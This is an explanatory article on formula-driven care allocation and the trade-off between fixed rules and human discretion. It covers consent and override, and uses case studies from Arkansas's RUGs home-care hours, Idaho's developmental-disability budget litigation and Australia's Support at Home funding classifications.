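# Automated care systems that follow a fixed definition of good care: rigidity, consent and human override

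## Formal definitions of good care and the role of human discretion

Automated care systems are procedures, usually run in software, that decide how much care a person gets or deliver the care themselves. Many of them use a fixed definition of good care. In a home-care programme, good care may mean hours of help in line with a disability score; in a transplant service, years of life gained; and for an insulin pump, time spent with blood sugar in a target range. The formal quantity or rule that defines good care for a system is its welfare objective. Designers can seldom directly measure what they care about, so they record a proxy, which is a measurable substitute, such as a mobility score for the need for help.

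Nurses, doctors and officials used to settle most such questions by discretion, the authority to judge, within limits, what a particular person should get, and many still do. Rules and discretion lead to different mistakes, which is why people have kept arguing over which to use through several generations of technology.

### From needs to a decision

Judges have had to spell out the steps English councils follow when deciding on care for disabled adults. The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of KM) v Cambridgeshire County Council* (2012) concerned a 26-year-old man who was born without eyes and had learning difficulties and an autistic spectrum disorder. Lord Wilson broke the council's task into stages. The council first identifies the person's needs, then decides which of them it must meet. It may apply a cut-off at this second stage. Government guidance sorted needs into critical,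 substantial, moderate and low, and Cambridgeshire had decided not to meet moderate or low needs. The council then works out what services the remaining needs require and, if the person takes money instead, what those services would reasonably cost. The council may consider its budget when setting the cut-off, but it has an absolute duty to meet any need that passes it, though it may choose a cheaper service that meets the need.

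Costing every service for every applicant from scratch takes a lot of staff time, so councils start with a formula. *Resource allocation systems* (2022) describes these formulas as algorithms, most of which score a needs questionnaire and convert the points into an indicative sum of money. Local Government Lawyer reported Lord Wilson's description of one version, in which staff give each eligible need points within a set band, add them up and read an annual sum off a table. He called it crucial that the points realistically match both the needs and the costs. According to a summary of the case at The National Archives, the table is lawful as an approximate starting point, but the council should then cost the actual services in enough detail to judge whether the sum is right. KM's points exceeded the table's maximum, which equated to £61,000, and the council used a second tool and awarded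 about £85,000 a year.

The National Archives' text of *Savva v Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea* describes a more ordinary case. Mrs Savva's 28 points came to £112.21. A questionnaire a few months earlier had produced £82.91, about a quarter less.

### An invented example

Suppose a home-care agency uses eight questions to assess a person's needs, covering washing, dressing, moving around the home, using the toilet, preparing meals, taking medicines, memory, and help at night. An assessor scores each from 0 (no help needed) to 5 (full help needed), and the total determines which of four funding tiers the person is in.

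| Tier | Points | Care per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–9 | 4 hours |
| 2 | 10–19 | 10 hours |
| 3 | 20–29 | 18 hours |
| 4 | 30–40 | 30 hours |

Anna had a stroke some years ago and her condition is steady. Her answers, in the order of the questions, are 4, 3, 3, 3, 4, 2, 0 and 2. They total 21 points, which puts her in tier 3 and gives her 18 hours of care. If the assessor sees her cross the room with a walking frame and gives her 1 instead of 3 for moving around the home, her total falls to 19 and her care to 10 hours. A difference of two points on a 40-point scale cuts her hours by 44%. If she had started from 25 points, the same change would not have reduced her hours at all. An agency could avoid this sudden drop by paying a little for each point, as the English tables roughly do, but then every point would be worth disputing for every client.

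Ben has multiple sclerosis. He would score 12 on his four good days each week and 31 on his three bad days. The assessor comes on a good day, so Ben is placed in tier 2 with 10 hours of care a week. At the agency's rate for each day's score, he needs 4 × 10/7 hours for the good days and 3 × 30/7 for the bad ones, about 18.6 hours in all. His average score, (4 × 12 + 3 × 31)/7, is about 20.1, which would put him in tier 3 with 18 hours, close to the total he needs. But if those hours were split into equal daily visits, he would be about an hour and three-quarters short on each bad day and have more than he needs on the others. An assessor who came on a bad day would have given him 30 hours, about 11 more than he needs, and if the budget is fixed, those extra hours come from another client.

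### Four sources of failure

Anna's family complain about tier 2. Nobody can tell from the total of 19 where the fault lies, and it could be in any of four quite different places.

Even if every answer is accurate, the result may be bad because the agency has the wrong objective. It defines good care as keeping people washed, fed and medicated, but Anna has no way of leaving the house. Objectives of this kind are political choices. The 1970 Act that governed KM's case listed outings, holidays, library facilities and a telephone among the things a council might have to arrange, but the invented agency asks about none of them.

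It is easy to record whether Anna can cross a room with a walking frame while a visitor watches. But this may be a poor proxy for what matters, which is whether she falls when she is alone at six in the morning.

A coding or data error can occur when an assessor types 1 instead of 3, or when a programmer translates the rule into software incorrectly. The programmer's mistake is harder to spot because it affects everyone. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, mention a Dutch case in which the student-finance software contained a reading of the travel-expenses rules that the administrative court did not accept.

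Ben's bad days are real and relevant, but the form has nowhere to record them. This is rigidity, a system's inability to respond to relevant facts that its inputs or rules do not cover. Bovens and Zouridis give an example from Dutch traffic law. A driver who could show that a traffic sign had been missing could once get the prosecutor to reduce the fine. After the country switched to cameras and automatic fines, the law no longer allowed this reduction, and the collection agency had no means of making it.

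The boundaries are not always sharp. One could describe Ben's problem as a poor proxy, because one day's answers stood in for a week, and it would become an ordinary measurement problem if the designers added a question about bad days. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Only the people who set the policy can change a wrong objective. Designers find poor proxies by comparing scores with what later happens to people. Audits catch data errors. The case for discretion is strongest when a fact is missing, because somebody close to the case has to be allowed to act on it.

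### Why institutions take discretion away

It helps to know what the officials did when they had it. Bovens and Zouridis describe the Dutch student-grants department before automation. Officials knew many of their applicants and sometimes rang them to ask how they were getting on, which sounds humane. They also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he decided that anyone who could afford a car could afford to pay for an education. (A car is a proxy too, and a bad one. Discretion doesn't dispense with proxies; it leaves them unwritten.)

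The department began using computers in the mid-1960s to store files and print letters. Each automated step required staff to standardise the step before it. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed, and after a new Act in 1986 the computer decided without them. A person looked at an application only if the student formally objected. Bovens and Zouridis accept with little reluctance that this made decisions fairer, since an expert system does not look out of the window to see which applicants came by car.

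Unequal treatment can also be too small for anyone present to notice. Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a study of frontline public workers such as teachers and police officers, cites research on Chicago emergency rooms in which black patients waited a little over three minutes longer than white patients. Lipsky attributes such patterns mainly to the structure of the work and much less to bad character. Because staff have too many clients and too little time, they sort people by type, and they draw those types from the prejudices of the surrounding society. They then remember the cases that confirm the sorting.

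Cost and the prospect of appeals are more mundane motives, and probably more common ones. Dutch citizens can challenge an official's decision in an administrative court without a lawyer, and an agency will presumably find it easier to defend a table it has applied to everybody than an official's impression of one applicant.

But a formula does not guarantee any of these benefits. Lucy Series (2013), a legal researcher, reported what she and Luke Clements had learned about the English points systems from freedom-of-information requests. Some councils refused to disclose how their systems worked, and the systems that were disclosed were often too complex for the researchers to extract clear criteria. A few systems ignored help from family, or counted it in ways that could penalise people who lived with a carer. Some councils ran one "universal" formula and then gave certain groups of clients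 far less than it indicated. Overall, the formulas did not accurately predict the budgets people received. On that evidence, the councils had kept their discretion but moved it to a later step that applicants could not see, which seems worse than either following a rule or openly using judgement.

### Why others defend it

Lipsky argues that much frontline work requires discretion. Some situations are too complicated for instructions to cover, and others call for a response to the person that no one can write down beforehand. The public wants officials to be impartial but also to show compassion in special circumstances. Reformers cannot fully achieve both, so they alternately tighten and loosen the rules.

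Staff often find ways around rules that confine them. Lipsky describes American veterans' hospitals that could treat outpatients only to prepare them for admission. Doctors put patients on the pre-admission list, but very few of them were ever admitted. When the hospitals opened an outpatient programme, one hospital enrolled 148 people in five months, including 51 from its pre-admission list, which fell from 122 to 73. The doctors were probably right about what their patients needed, but they filled the records with planned admissions that nobody expected to happen. A system that learns from such records will learn from these misleading entries too.

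Davy, in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, draws on Lipsky to criticise automated assessment of older people in Australia. She argues that processing everyone in the same way with a standard tool is not the same as treating them fairly, especially when the standard is secret and the person does not fit its categories. Her point is sound as far as it goes, but Lipsky's book is also one of the fullest accounts of how discretion harms clients who are poor, awkward or foreign to the official. Anyone who accepts his case for discretion should also accept his evidence of these harms.

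Bovens and Zouridis make a different objection, that automation shifts power from the official at the desk to the designers and legal staff who define vague terms and turn statutes into decision trees. One official's prejudice affects only that official's clients, while a designer's definition affects every applicant, none of whom ever meets the designer. They therefore propose that parliament examine the software as it would a law, that agencies publish the decision trees, and that hardship clauses let citizens raise circumstances the algorithm does not cover.

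They limit their claim to agencies that handle thousands of routine legal cases, and leave open whether the same could happen in nursing or teaching. They also observe that if/then rules translate easily into code, while laws that state a goal and require an official to weigh interests do not. Care law tends to state a goal. The duty in KM's case was to do what was "necessary in order to meet the needs" of a particular man. A points table replaces that goal with conditions, which causes much of the trouble with such tables.

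Annemarie Mol (2008) goes further in *The Logic of Care*, a study of diabetes treatment in the Netherlands, and questions whether anyone can fix the objective in advance. She criticizes the ideal of patient choice rather than algorithms. In what she calls the logic of choice, professionals present the facts, the patient weighs them and picks a goal, and treatment follows as the means. In the logic of care, patient and professionals start without a goal and find it by trying things, seeing what goes wrong and adjusting.

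Mol's best evidence is that two publications from the same hospital disagreed about when blood sugar becomes too low. A textbook put the limit at 3.5 millimoles per litre, near the level at which patients begin to feel unwell, while a doctoral thesis put it at 3.9, where a healthy body starts to correct itself. Neither was wrong, since the first figure suited consultations with patients and the second suited research. The upper limit depends even more on the patient's circumstances. Staying below 10 lowers the risk of blindness and nerve damage, but a patient Mol describes, who runs a small company and drives to see clients, deliberately keeps his blood sugar high because a sudden low at the wheel could kill someone. A system that scored him on time below 10 would record poor care because it would not take his driving into account.

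Mol concedes that extreme blood sugar levels leave little to discuss. A patient at 2 needs to eat immediately, and a level of 15 does damage whatever the patient's plans, so a fixed rule works well in both cases. Her account has a larger gap when care is scarce. A doctor and a patient can spend years adjusting a target because nobody else's treatment depends on it. An agency dividing a fixed number of hours among many people has to compare their needs, which it cannot do if each person has defined them differently.

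### Consent, capacity and who can change the result

Consent is permission from someone who understands what is being offered and is free to refuse. Capacity is the ability to take in the information relevant to a particular decision, weigh it and communicate a choice. A person can lose and regain capacity, and may have it for one decision but not another. Making a choice that others think foolish does not prove that a person lacks capacity. Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good, and it needs the most justification when the person has capacity. When the person lacks capacity, someone else has to decide, and the question becomes who that should be and what standard they should use.

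These terms don't settle every case. Mol recalls a debate about a patient on an open psychiatric ward who would not get out of bed. Most of the ethicists wanted to let him stay there, since he was harming nobody. One asked whether he was capable of choosing. A psychiatrist answered that a ward, like a family, has shared routines. Then a retired professor of psychotherapy said that, with enough staff, he would send a nurse to sit by the bed and ask what was the matter. He thought that leaving the man there by "choice" neglected him as much as forcing him up would. A form with boxes only for "accepts" and "refuses" would leave out the conversation the professor proposed.

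Consent also protects people unevenly. Anna can refuse any visit the agency offers, but she cannot get tier 3 by refusing tier 2. When someone's complaint is too little care, the right to refuse barely helps, and they depend on somebody being able to change the result.

An override occurs when someone with the authority replaces the system's result at the time of the decision, for example when the assessor at Anna's kitchen table uses her authority to put Anna back into tier 3. Anna's own "no, I don't want a stranger washing me" is a refusal, and it needs no authority beyond her capacity to decide. Escalation occurs when an assessor who doubts the result but may not change it passes it to a supervisor who may. Review comes after the decision, when another official, a tribunal or a court looks at it again.

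An override is quick, but it brings back the favouritism the rule was meant to prevent. It also depends on the assessor disagreeing with the system, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Escalation adds a second person's judgement but takes longer. Review can be the most thorough of these and is usually the slowest. If Anna wins after six months, she has already gone without 208 hours of help. Review also reaches only the people who ask for it. Lipsky noted that clients who press their claims risk being seen as troublemakers by the staff they depend on, and many of those who most need a review are too ill or tired to start one.

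## Home-care hours set by formula in Arkansas and Idaho

In January 2016 Arkansas began to set home-care hours much as the invented agency does, with a questionnaire, a set of categories and a fixed number of hours for each category. Its programme, ARChoices, provides aides who help older and disabled people wash, dress and eat. Everyone in it is disabled enough to qualify for a nursing home. Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for the programme. The federal government provides about 70% of the money and the state provides the rest. *ARChoices*, a 2017 handout from Legal Aid of Arkansas, the non-profit law firm that fought the state over the programme, cites the state's estimate that care costs an average of $18,170 a year for a person in ARChoices and $50,100 for a person in an institution. Home care that keeps someone out of a nursing home can save at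 least as much as it costs, so a bad cut in hours may also cost the state money.

### From a nurse's judgement to 23 groups

Until 2013, a nurse from the Arkansas Department of Human Services visited each applicant, asked about 30 questions and decided how many hours of home care to give. In practice, people aged 65 and over could get at most 48 hours a week, and younger people could get 56. The department then gave its nurses ArPath, a questionnaire of more than 280 questions, but still let them decide the hours. In 2016 it merged the programmes for older and younger people. Nurses still asked the questions, but a set of algorithms called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) now calculated the hours from the answers.

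The nurse records how much help the person needs with tasks such as turning over in bed, getting on and off the toilet, or getting food to the mouth, generally on a scale from 0 (independent) to 6 (total dependence). Cooking does not count towards the eating score. The nurse also enters diagnoses such as multiple sclerosis and cerebral palsy, treatments such as dialysis, equipment such as ventilators, and recent problems such as fever, vomiting or pressure sores. The software works through 16 pages of criteria and places the person in one of 23 groups. The department assigned each group a number of weekly hours, and the person gets that number.

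The maximum was 81 hours, but by September 2016 nobody had qualified for it, and by that November only 158 people were in the group that received 46. Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Care-hours algorithm favored* reported that most recipients could get fewer than 40 hours, with more for people who met special criteria, such as being on a breathing machine or a feeding tube. The new scheme therefore reduced the maximum hours for many people who needed constant help but no machine, and would have done so even if the software had no errors. Small facts could also move a person between groups. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the litigation, said in a press report excerpted on Slashdot that a single point, such as one for a fever in the past three days, could make a huge difference.

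Officials would have had little basis for checking whether a group's hours were right. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, the department admitted in court papers that it had lost the data behind those hours. Craig Cloud, the director of the division in charge, and his senior staff testified that they could not explain the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could.

### Who lost hours

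By May 2016, 47% of the people whom nurses had assessed with ArPath had lost hours, 43% had gained hours and 10% had stayed the same. Legal Aid put the number who lost hours at about 4,000. Critics of the formula seldom mention the people who gained, and the percentages don't show whether the nurses' judgment or the formula was the better measure of need. With at most 23 possible awards, few people would have kept exactly their old hours even if both methods were sound. The size of the changes and whether people needed the hours they lost matter more, but the department published data on neither.

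Legal Aid's clients, about 100 people, had mostly been getting 40 hours or more and had lost between 20% and 60% of them. Justia's summary of a later state case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, gives 43% as the average cut the plaintiffs alleged. People who lose the most hours are the most likely to call a lawyer, so neither figure describes the other people whose hours were cut. Both figures are consistent with a scheme that had lowered the maximum hours.

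Ethel Jacobs was 90, bed-ridden with advanced dementia, and was fed through a tube. Aides looked after her while her son was at work. Legal Aid of Arkansas reported that the new system cut her care from 46 to 35 hours a week. At her trial, Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, who had invented the algorithms, found that the department's software had put her in a less severe group than it should have. The Markup (2020) reported that advocates discovered another error during litigation, the vendor's failure to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people.

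Both were mistakes in translating the method into software. A nurse could hardly have spotted the faulty code, but a nurse at Jacobs's bedside might well have doubted that 35 hours was enough. Under the old system the nurse could have acted on that doubt and set the hours, but under the new one nurses could not override the formula.

In a press report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and cannot use her hands, described having nobody to help her use the toilet. De Liban spoke of clients who had bed sores because no one came to turn them. He was their lawyer and was describing people who had sought his help, but one would expect such injuries when someone who cannot move loses a third of their care.

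Refusing care could not restore the lost hours, so these people depended on appeals, in which a hearing officer would consider whether the new hours met their needs. They had 30 days to appeal, but only 10 if they wanted to keep their old hours in the meantime, and those who lost owed the department for the extra care. Legal Aid told clients that the department could not take their Social Security to recover the debt. Someone without a lawyer might not have known that and might have accepted the cut.

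### Rulings about notice

D. Price Marshall, a federal judge, heard the first lawsuit. His July 2016 order in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), barred the department from reducing Jacobs's hours before he had decided her case, but he declined to stop the assessment tool or the programme. After a three-day trial, he ruled that the department had not given her adequate notice. The department had to restore her hours until it explained in writing the specific reasons for changing them, and it promised to correct its notices for everyone else.

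The US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas permanently dismissed Jacobs's broader claim that the scheme lacked "ascertainable standards", meaning rules clear enough for people to find out what earns hours. Judge Marshall's ruling left the formula in place days after its inventor had found that the software placed Jacobs incorrectly. Marshall later awarded Legal Aid only half the legal fees it had requested, partly because it had not won all its claims, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*.

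In January 2017 seven other people sued in a state court, arguing that the Arkansas Department of Human Services had not properly told the public that a formula would set home-care hours instead of nurses. Judge Wendell Griffen protected their hours while the case ran, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order. On 14 May 2018 Griffen ruled in their favour. According to the department's summary, he found that its public notice had not referred to the specific nature and significance of the change in method. He barred the department from using RUGs for anybody until it had adopted the rule properly.

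Public notice matters because public comment is one of the few chances outsiders have to question a formula before it affects anyone. Someone with cerebral palsy, for example, might have asked how the formula treated that condition. But the victory over notice only delayed the algorithm. Within five months, the department had held five public hearings and adopted a permanent rule for the same algorithm, and Griffen let it start again on 8 October 2018.

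### A halt with no fallback

During those five months the department said it had no lawful way to decide anyone's hours, and it stopped processing new applications and annual reassessments. It first responded with an emergency rule, which Arkansas allows without public notice when there is "imminent peril" to health or when federal law requires it. Officials told legislators that the ordinary procedure would take 90 to 100 days, and a spokeswoman said they would not make thousands of people wait when a faster, legal route existed. Tom Masseau, then director of Disability Rights Arkansas, answered that the department could have put the rule out for comment at any time since the suit began in January 2017, and that his group had suggested doing so. Legislators approved the emergency rule, but within days Griffen suspended it and held the department in contempt.

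De Liban proposed letting nurses decide again, as they had until 2016. The department asked the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that approves such programmes, whether it could manage without the algorithm. George Failla, a deputy director at CMS, replied that the agency had approved ARChoices only with this assessment process. "CMS would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion," he wrote, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. A state that broke the terms of its approval could lose the federal money.

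De Liban called the state's inquiry "very short and slanted" and said that federal regulations did not require an algorithm. He was right about the history, since CMS had helped to pay for Arkansas's earlier programmes when nurses chose the hours. University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* also reports that Vincent Mor, a health policy professor at Brown University, said some smaller states rely on personal assessments alone. But Arkansas's earlier approvals had expired, and the department said it had won approval for ARChoices on the understanding that it would use an objective tool. Federal law may have allowed discretion in general while this approval ruled it out. Nobody had written into the approval what should happen if the tool became unavailable, which would have been easy to do in 2015.

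The state also had reasons to want a formula. The University of Michigan IHPI notes that growing need has pushed states to look for ways to contain costs and distribute the resources they have. A common scale lets states compare clients even though no single nurse has met them all, which is a fair argument for asking everyone the same questions. It does not justify giving a nurse who sees an absurd result no way to report it to someone who can change it.

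By 11 June 2018, four weeks after the ruling, 870 applications and 1,360 annual assessments were waiting. By the time Griffen lifted the ban in October, the backlog had reached almost 2,400 applications and more than 2,800 assessments, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The ban protected existing clients from further cuts by the formula, but applicants waited without the programme's help. Marshall's narrower 2016 order had delayed no one but protected only Jacobs.

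The Arkansas Supreme Court voted five to two in April 2019 to overturn the contempt finding. The majority held that adopting an emergency rule was a proper way to comply. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, pointing out that the department had not shown that it asked CMS about other methods before declaring an emergency. He had a point about the timing, because Failla's email came almost a month after the emergency rule.

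### The system that replaced it

Arkansas dropped RUGs anyway, and on 1 January 2019 it introduced the Arkansas Independent Assessment. According to the plaintiffs in *Elder v. Putnam*, a federal case about the new system, a nurse from a private company, Optum, visits the person and asks the questions, and an algorithm sorts the answers into tiers that determine whether the person is eligible. They say the department then allocates services to each person who qualifies in an individual plan, and one of its own nurses sends out the plan with a notice that starts the right to appeal.

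In *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, the plaintiffs' lawyers say the new system was less technically complex than the old one but found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care. If that is right, the simpler algorithm did more drastic harm, because the people it found ineligible lost all their care, whereas RUGs would have cut some of their hours. By April 2019, Legal Aid had heard from about 30 people whom the department had removed. The new tool had classed some as needing too little care for the programme and others as needing too much.

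Ginger Elder sued in May 2019, and Benjamin Taylor and Jacquelyn Dearmore joined her the next year. All three had immediately appealed and asked to keep their care during the appeal, as the constitutional right to fair procedure (due process) entitled them to do. They said the department stopped it anyway, leaving them without care at home for several months. State immunity normally prevents people from recovering money from the state in such cases, so the plaintiffs' lawyers sued individual officials and persuaded the courts to let the case go ahead.

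Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* reports that under the 2023 settlement each of the three plaintiffs received $120,000, and $100,000 went towards legal fees and costs. Care now continues automatically for anyone who appeals a cut by the deadline, unless that person opts out. The department extended the deadline from 30 days to 35, agreed to change its notices, and must report the number of timely appeals to Legal Aid. These changes help people stay safe while they dispute a result, but they don't change the assessment itself. As far as the public record of the Elder case shows, Arkansas still allocates care by the 2019 method, in which an algorithm determines who qualifies and an individual plan sets out the services. About 11,000 people were in the programme by the time of the settlement.

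### How Idaho priced each answer

In Idaho a court did examine whether the formula was any good. The state's programme for adults with developmental disabilities, such as Down's syndrome or autism, gives each person a yearly budget instead of weekly hours, and their plan of services must fit within it. On 1 July 2011 the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare sent notices cutting these budgets, by as much as 40% according to National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. The department at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. A man known in court as K.W. and others sued in 2012, and *K.W. v. Armstrong* became a class action for everyone in the programme, about 3,600 people.

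The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains the calculation. An assessor visits the person, together with a guardian or relative, and fills in a six-page inventory of needs. For using the toilet, for example, the choices are independent, supervision, assistance or total support. The software starts everyone from a constant sum and then adds or subtracts an amount for each answer:

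budget = constant + amount for answer 1 + amount for answer 2 + …

The calculation for one plaintiff, K.C., started at $24,476.75. It subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which brought the total to $30,167.94 before the software processed her remaining answers. She would have had trouble saying what was wrong with any of these figures, because they came from a statistical analysis of other people's records.

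The department had begun with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010. It threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in its systems. Many of the rest were incomplete or unbelievable (one person's budget was $24 million), and 243 lacked full totals for the claims Medicaid had paid. The department loaded 998 records into its software, which could use only 733, and the department did not find out why. A later analysis showed that essential assessment data were missing. The 733 records were 21% of the original 3,512, so 79% went unused, not 66% as the court stated.

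Idaho replied that the final sample was still statistically significant. A sample of 733 can be large enough to fit a formula of this kind if the missing records resemble the ones that remain. The department's own analyst had found some differences, with one region substantially underrepresented, probably because its record-keeping had changed. Judge B. Lynn Winmill added that so many known errors suggest unknown ones and poor quality control.

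Basing the formula on past claims raises another problem, which the ruling does not discuss. The formula uses what Medicaid once paid for a person as a proxy for what that person needed. If people in some situation were getting too little help in 2009, the formula would treat that amount as adequate.

The court's strongest evidence came from the department's own staff. One manager estimated that about 15% of participants might need more than their calculated budget, and the analyst put the figure at up to 10%, so by either estimate the formula could fail hundreds of people. The department argued that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. Winmill answered that this was no help to the people at the other end. The department also knew that it should recalculate the tool every year and had not done so, and it had never counted how many people received too little. (A manager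 testified that lawyers had advised it to halt testing during the lawsuit.)

Idaho had once let staff reconsider budgets, and they raised 62% of those they reviewed, but the department abolished the process. The figure doesn't mean that 62% of all budgets were wrong, because people ask for reconsideration when they think their budget is too low, and a sympathetic reviewer may be generous. Still, reviewers who raised most of the budgets they saw were finding something the formula missed.

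### An appeal that could not correct the formula

An informal review by one of two managers took its place, and they could raise a budget only for "health and safety". Neither the legislature nor the department had defined the phrase, so the managers used their own judgement, and they gave no reasons to the people they turned down. The state had removed discretion from the calculation but kept it, without written standards, in the review of complaints. The next stage was a hearing, but the hearing officer could not change the budget, only confirm the decision or send it back.

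Few participants could manage any of this alone. Almost 39% had no legal guardian or conservator. Penny Klossner, who coordinated services for people in the programme, told the court that most of her clients could not read the notice. Helpers had to prepare appeals largely without pay.

Part of each Idaho budget depended on the Scales of Independent Behavior, a commercial test in which the assessor rates dozens of abilities and copies the scores by hand onto worksheets. A difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the completed booklet but could not copy it or use it at a hearing, because the publisher feared lost sales and "teaching to the test". The second fear is reasonable, since people who know which answers affect their budget may shade them. Legal Aid in Arkansas gave clients a handout listing the factors that count, but also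 urged them to describe their abilities realistically. Judge Winmill decided that the risk of uncorrected error outweighed the publisher's interest, which a court could protect in other ways.

He held that the unreliable tool arbitrarily deprived people of property. The federal appeals court had already ruled that participants had a property interest in their benefits, which let him review the formula's quality. He did not design a better formula; experts for the two sides disagreed about how to do that, and he said he was "not requiring perfection". He ordered the department to produce plans for improving and regularly testing the tool, defining "health and safety", allowing challenges to the test booklet, and finding each participant a competent helper before confirming a cut. He also rejected the claim that Idaho had to ignore its budget altogether.

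### Ten years on the old budgets

The two sides settled later in 2016. The state agreed to build a new budget tool with an outside consultant and advice from participants, and to pay and train people to help with appeals. The ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group representing the participants, announced that the state would also check the tool's accuracy regularly. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* explains that, until the new tool was ready, each person's budget would stay at the highest level received since 1 July 2011. This gave Idaho a fallback that Arkansas lacked. The old formula kept running, so newcomers could still get a budget, but it could not cut existing participants' budgets below what they already had.

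Both sides hoped to have the new tool by 2019. A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers compared three assessments, and the department chose one called the Supports Intensity Scale. Nobody, including the lawyers, seems to have asked at the start whether participants could see the user's manual. When the lawyers later asked for it, the scale's publisher refused to release it. In August 2023 the court ruled that the state could not base budgets on a test while hiding the manual, a plan that "defies logic", in words quoted in ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). The publisher then stopped working with Idaho.

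As a condition of extra pandemic funding, CMS had told Idaho to run the old and new assessments side by side for a time. The department decided that two assessments would burden participants, so it postponed the new one on its own authority and missed a June 2022 court deadline. Running both would have been expensive, but it would have shown how the new tool assessed people before anyone depended on it.

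In March 2025 Winmill found the department in contempt, though he called it a close decision. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* records that the plaintiffs had asked him to drop the formula for anyone who did not want it until the permanent tool was ready, and to set budgets by the cost of the services in each person's approved plan. That would have put judgement about the individual first. He refused because the change would have needed approval from CMS and the legislature, the department warned of higher costs and waiting lists, and he thought it would delay the permanent tool. He wrote that thirteen years on the case had taught him that federal courts "aren't at their best" when supervising such settlements.

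In January 2026, Idaho said in the Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) that it was starting over and still looking for a model. Participants therefore remain on the old formula, with their earlier, higher budgets as a minimum. Those whose needs have grown can ask for more on health and safety grounds, which are now defined in writing. Newer participants have no budget from before the cuts, so they presumably depend more on the formula, which the court found unreliable in 2016.

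The delay has also affected the companies that provide the care. In 2022 legislators raised the rates for supported living, the daily help that keeps many of these adults out of institutions, partly to pay for services under the new tool. Spokane Public Radio's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026) reports that they have since withdrawn part of that increase, cutting $21.8 million starting in July 2026. Together with an earlier reduction, this lowers the rates by 10%, though supporters of the cut say the rates remain 33% higher than four years ago. Jodi New, who owns one of the companies, told legislators that the cut would force some providers to close, which could leave participants with a protected budget but no provider.

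## Australia's home-care funding algorithm: how it scores people and where it errs

Since 1 November 2025, Australia has used a formula to set older people's home-care budgets nationwide. The programme, Support at Home, replaced Home Care Packages and pays for services such as cleaning, personal care, nursing and physiotherapy. According to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages on 30 June 2026, and over 106,000 were waiting for their approved level of help.

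As in Arkansas, an assessor asks the questions, software calculates the result, and the assessor is not allowed to change it. But Australia put much of the calculation into published regulations, so people can see the thresholds without going to court. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2025), people who already had a Home Care Package kept the same funding when they moved to the new program. The algorithm therefore sets budgets only for newcomers and people who are reassessed.

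### From the interview to a level

The questionnaire is called the Integrated Assessment Tool. Under the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026), non-clinical assessors can complete home support assessments and clinical assessors can complete comprehensive ones. The trade news site HelloCare (2025) reported that assessors see people at home or talk to them by phone.

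The questions cover walking, using the toilet, housework, shopping, medicines, money, memory, mood, physical health and any family carer. The tool also contains 11 validated instruments, standard tests checked against other measures of the same problem. They include the de Morton Mobility Index, the Geriatric Depression Scale, tests of cognition, and scales for urinary and faecal incontinence. Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law show that assessors use one or more of these as required, so few people are likely to take them all.

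Qualifying for some help is fairly easy. Under the *Aged Care Rules 2025* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025), a person can meet the scoring test by scoring above zero on the psychological questions or below 14 on seven everyday tasks, such as cooking and using the telephone. Most of the argument is about how much help people then get, which depends on two scores and a yes-or-no question.

The functional independence score runs from 0 to 48, and a higher score means the person can do more. The needs met score runs from 0 to 36, and a higher score means the person's needs are already being met better. The yes-or-no question is whether the person has "significant compounding factors", meaning problems that make care more complicated than the two scores suggest. The software decides this from the answers to questions about cognition and medical conditions, social life, continence, the carer,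 mental health, and frailty.

The table below combines the Rules, as the minister made them in September 2025, with the yearly budgets in *What do Support at Home classifications mean?*, a guide by the online care platform Mable. The Commonwealth Home Support Program (CHSP) is a separate programme that provides more basic help.

| Functional independence | Needs met | No significant compounding factors | Significant compounding factors |
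|---|---|---|---|
| 42–48 | 0–36 | CHSP | CHSP |
| 35–41 | 31–36 | CHSP | CHSP |
| 35–41 | 0–30 | CHSP | Level 1: $10,731 |
| 30–34 | 30–36 | Level 1: $10,731 | Level 2: $16,034 |
| 30–34 | 0–29 | Level 2: $16,034 | Level 3: $21,966 |
| 25–29 | 28–36 | Level 3: $21,966 | Level 4: $29,696 |
| 25–29 | 0–27 | Level 4: $29,696 | Level 5: $39,697 |
| 0–24 | 29–36 | Level 5: $39,697 | Level 6: $48,114 |
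| 0–24 | 23–28 | Level 6: $48,114 | Level 7: $58,148 |
| 0–24 | 0–22 | Level 7: $58,148 | Level 8: $78,106 |

These amounts applied in November 2025. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing takes 10% of each budget for care management, so a person in level 4 had about $26,700 for everything else. The department's *Funding for Support at Home* announced higher rates from 1 October 2026 to cover a pay rise for nurses.

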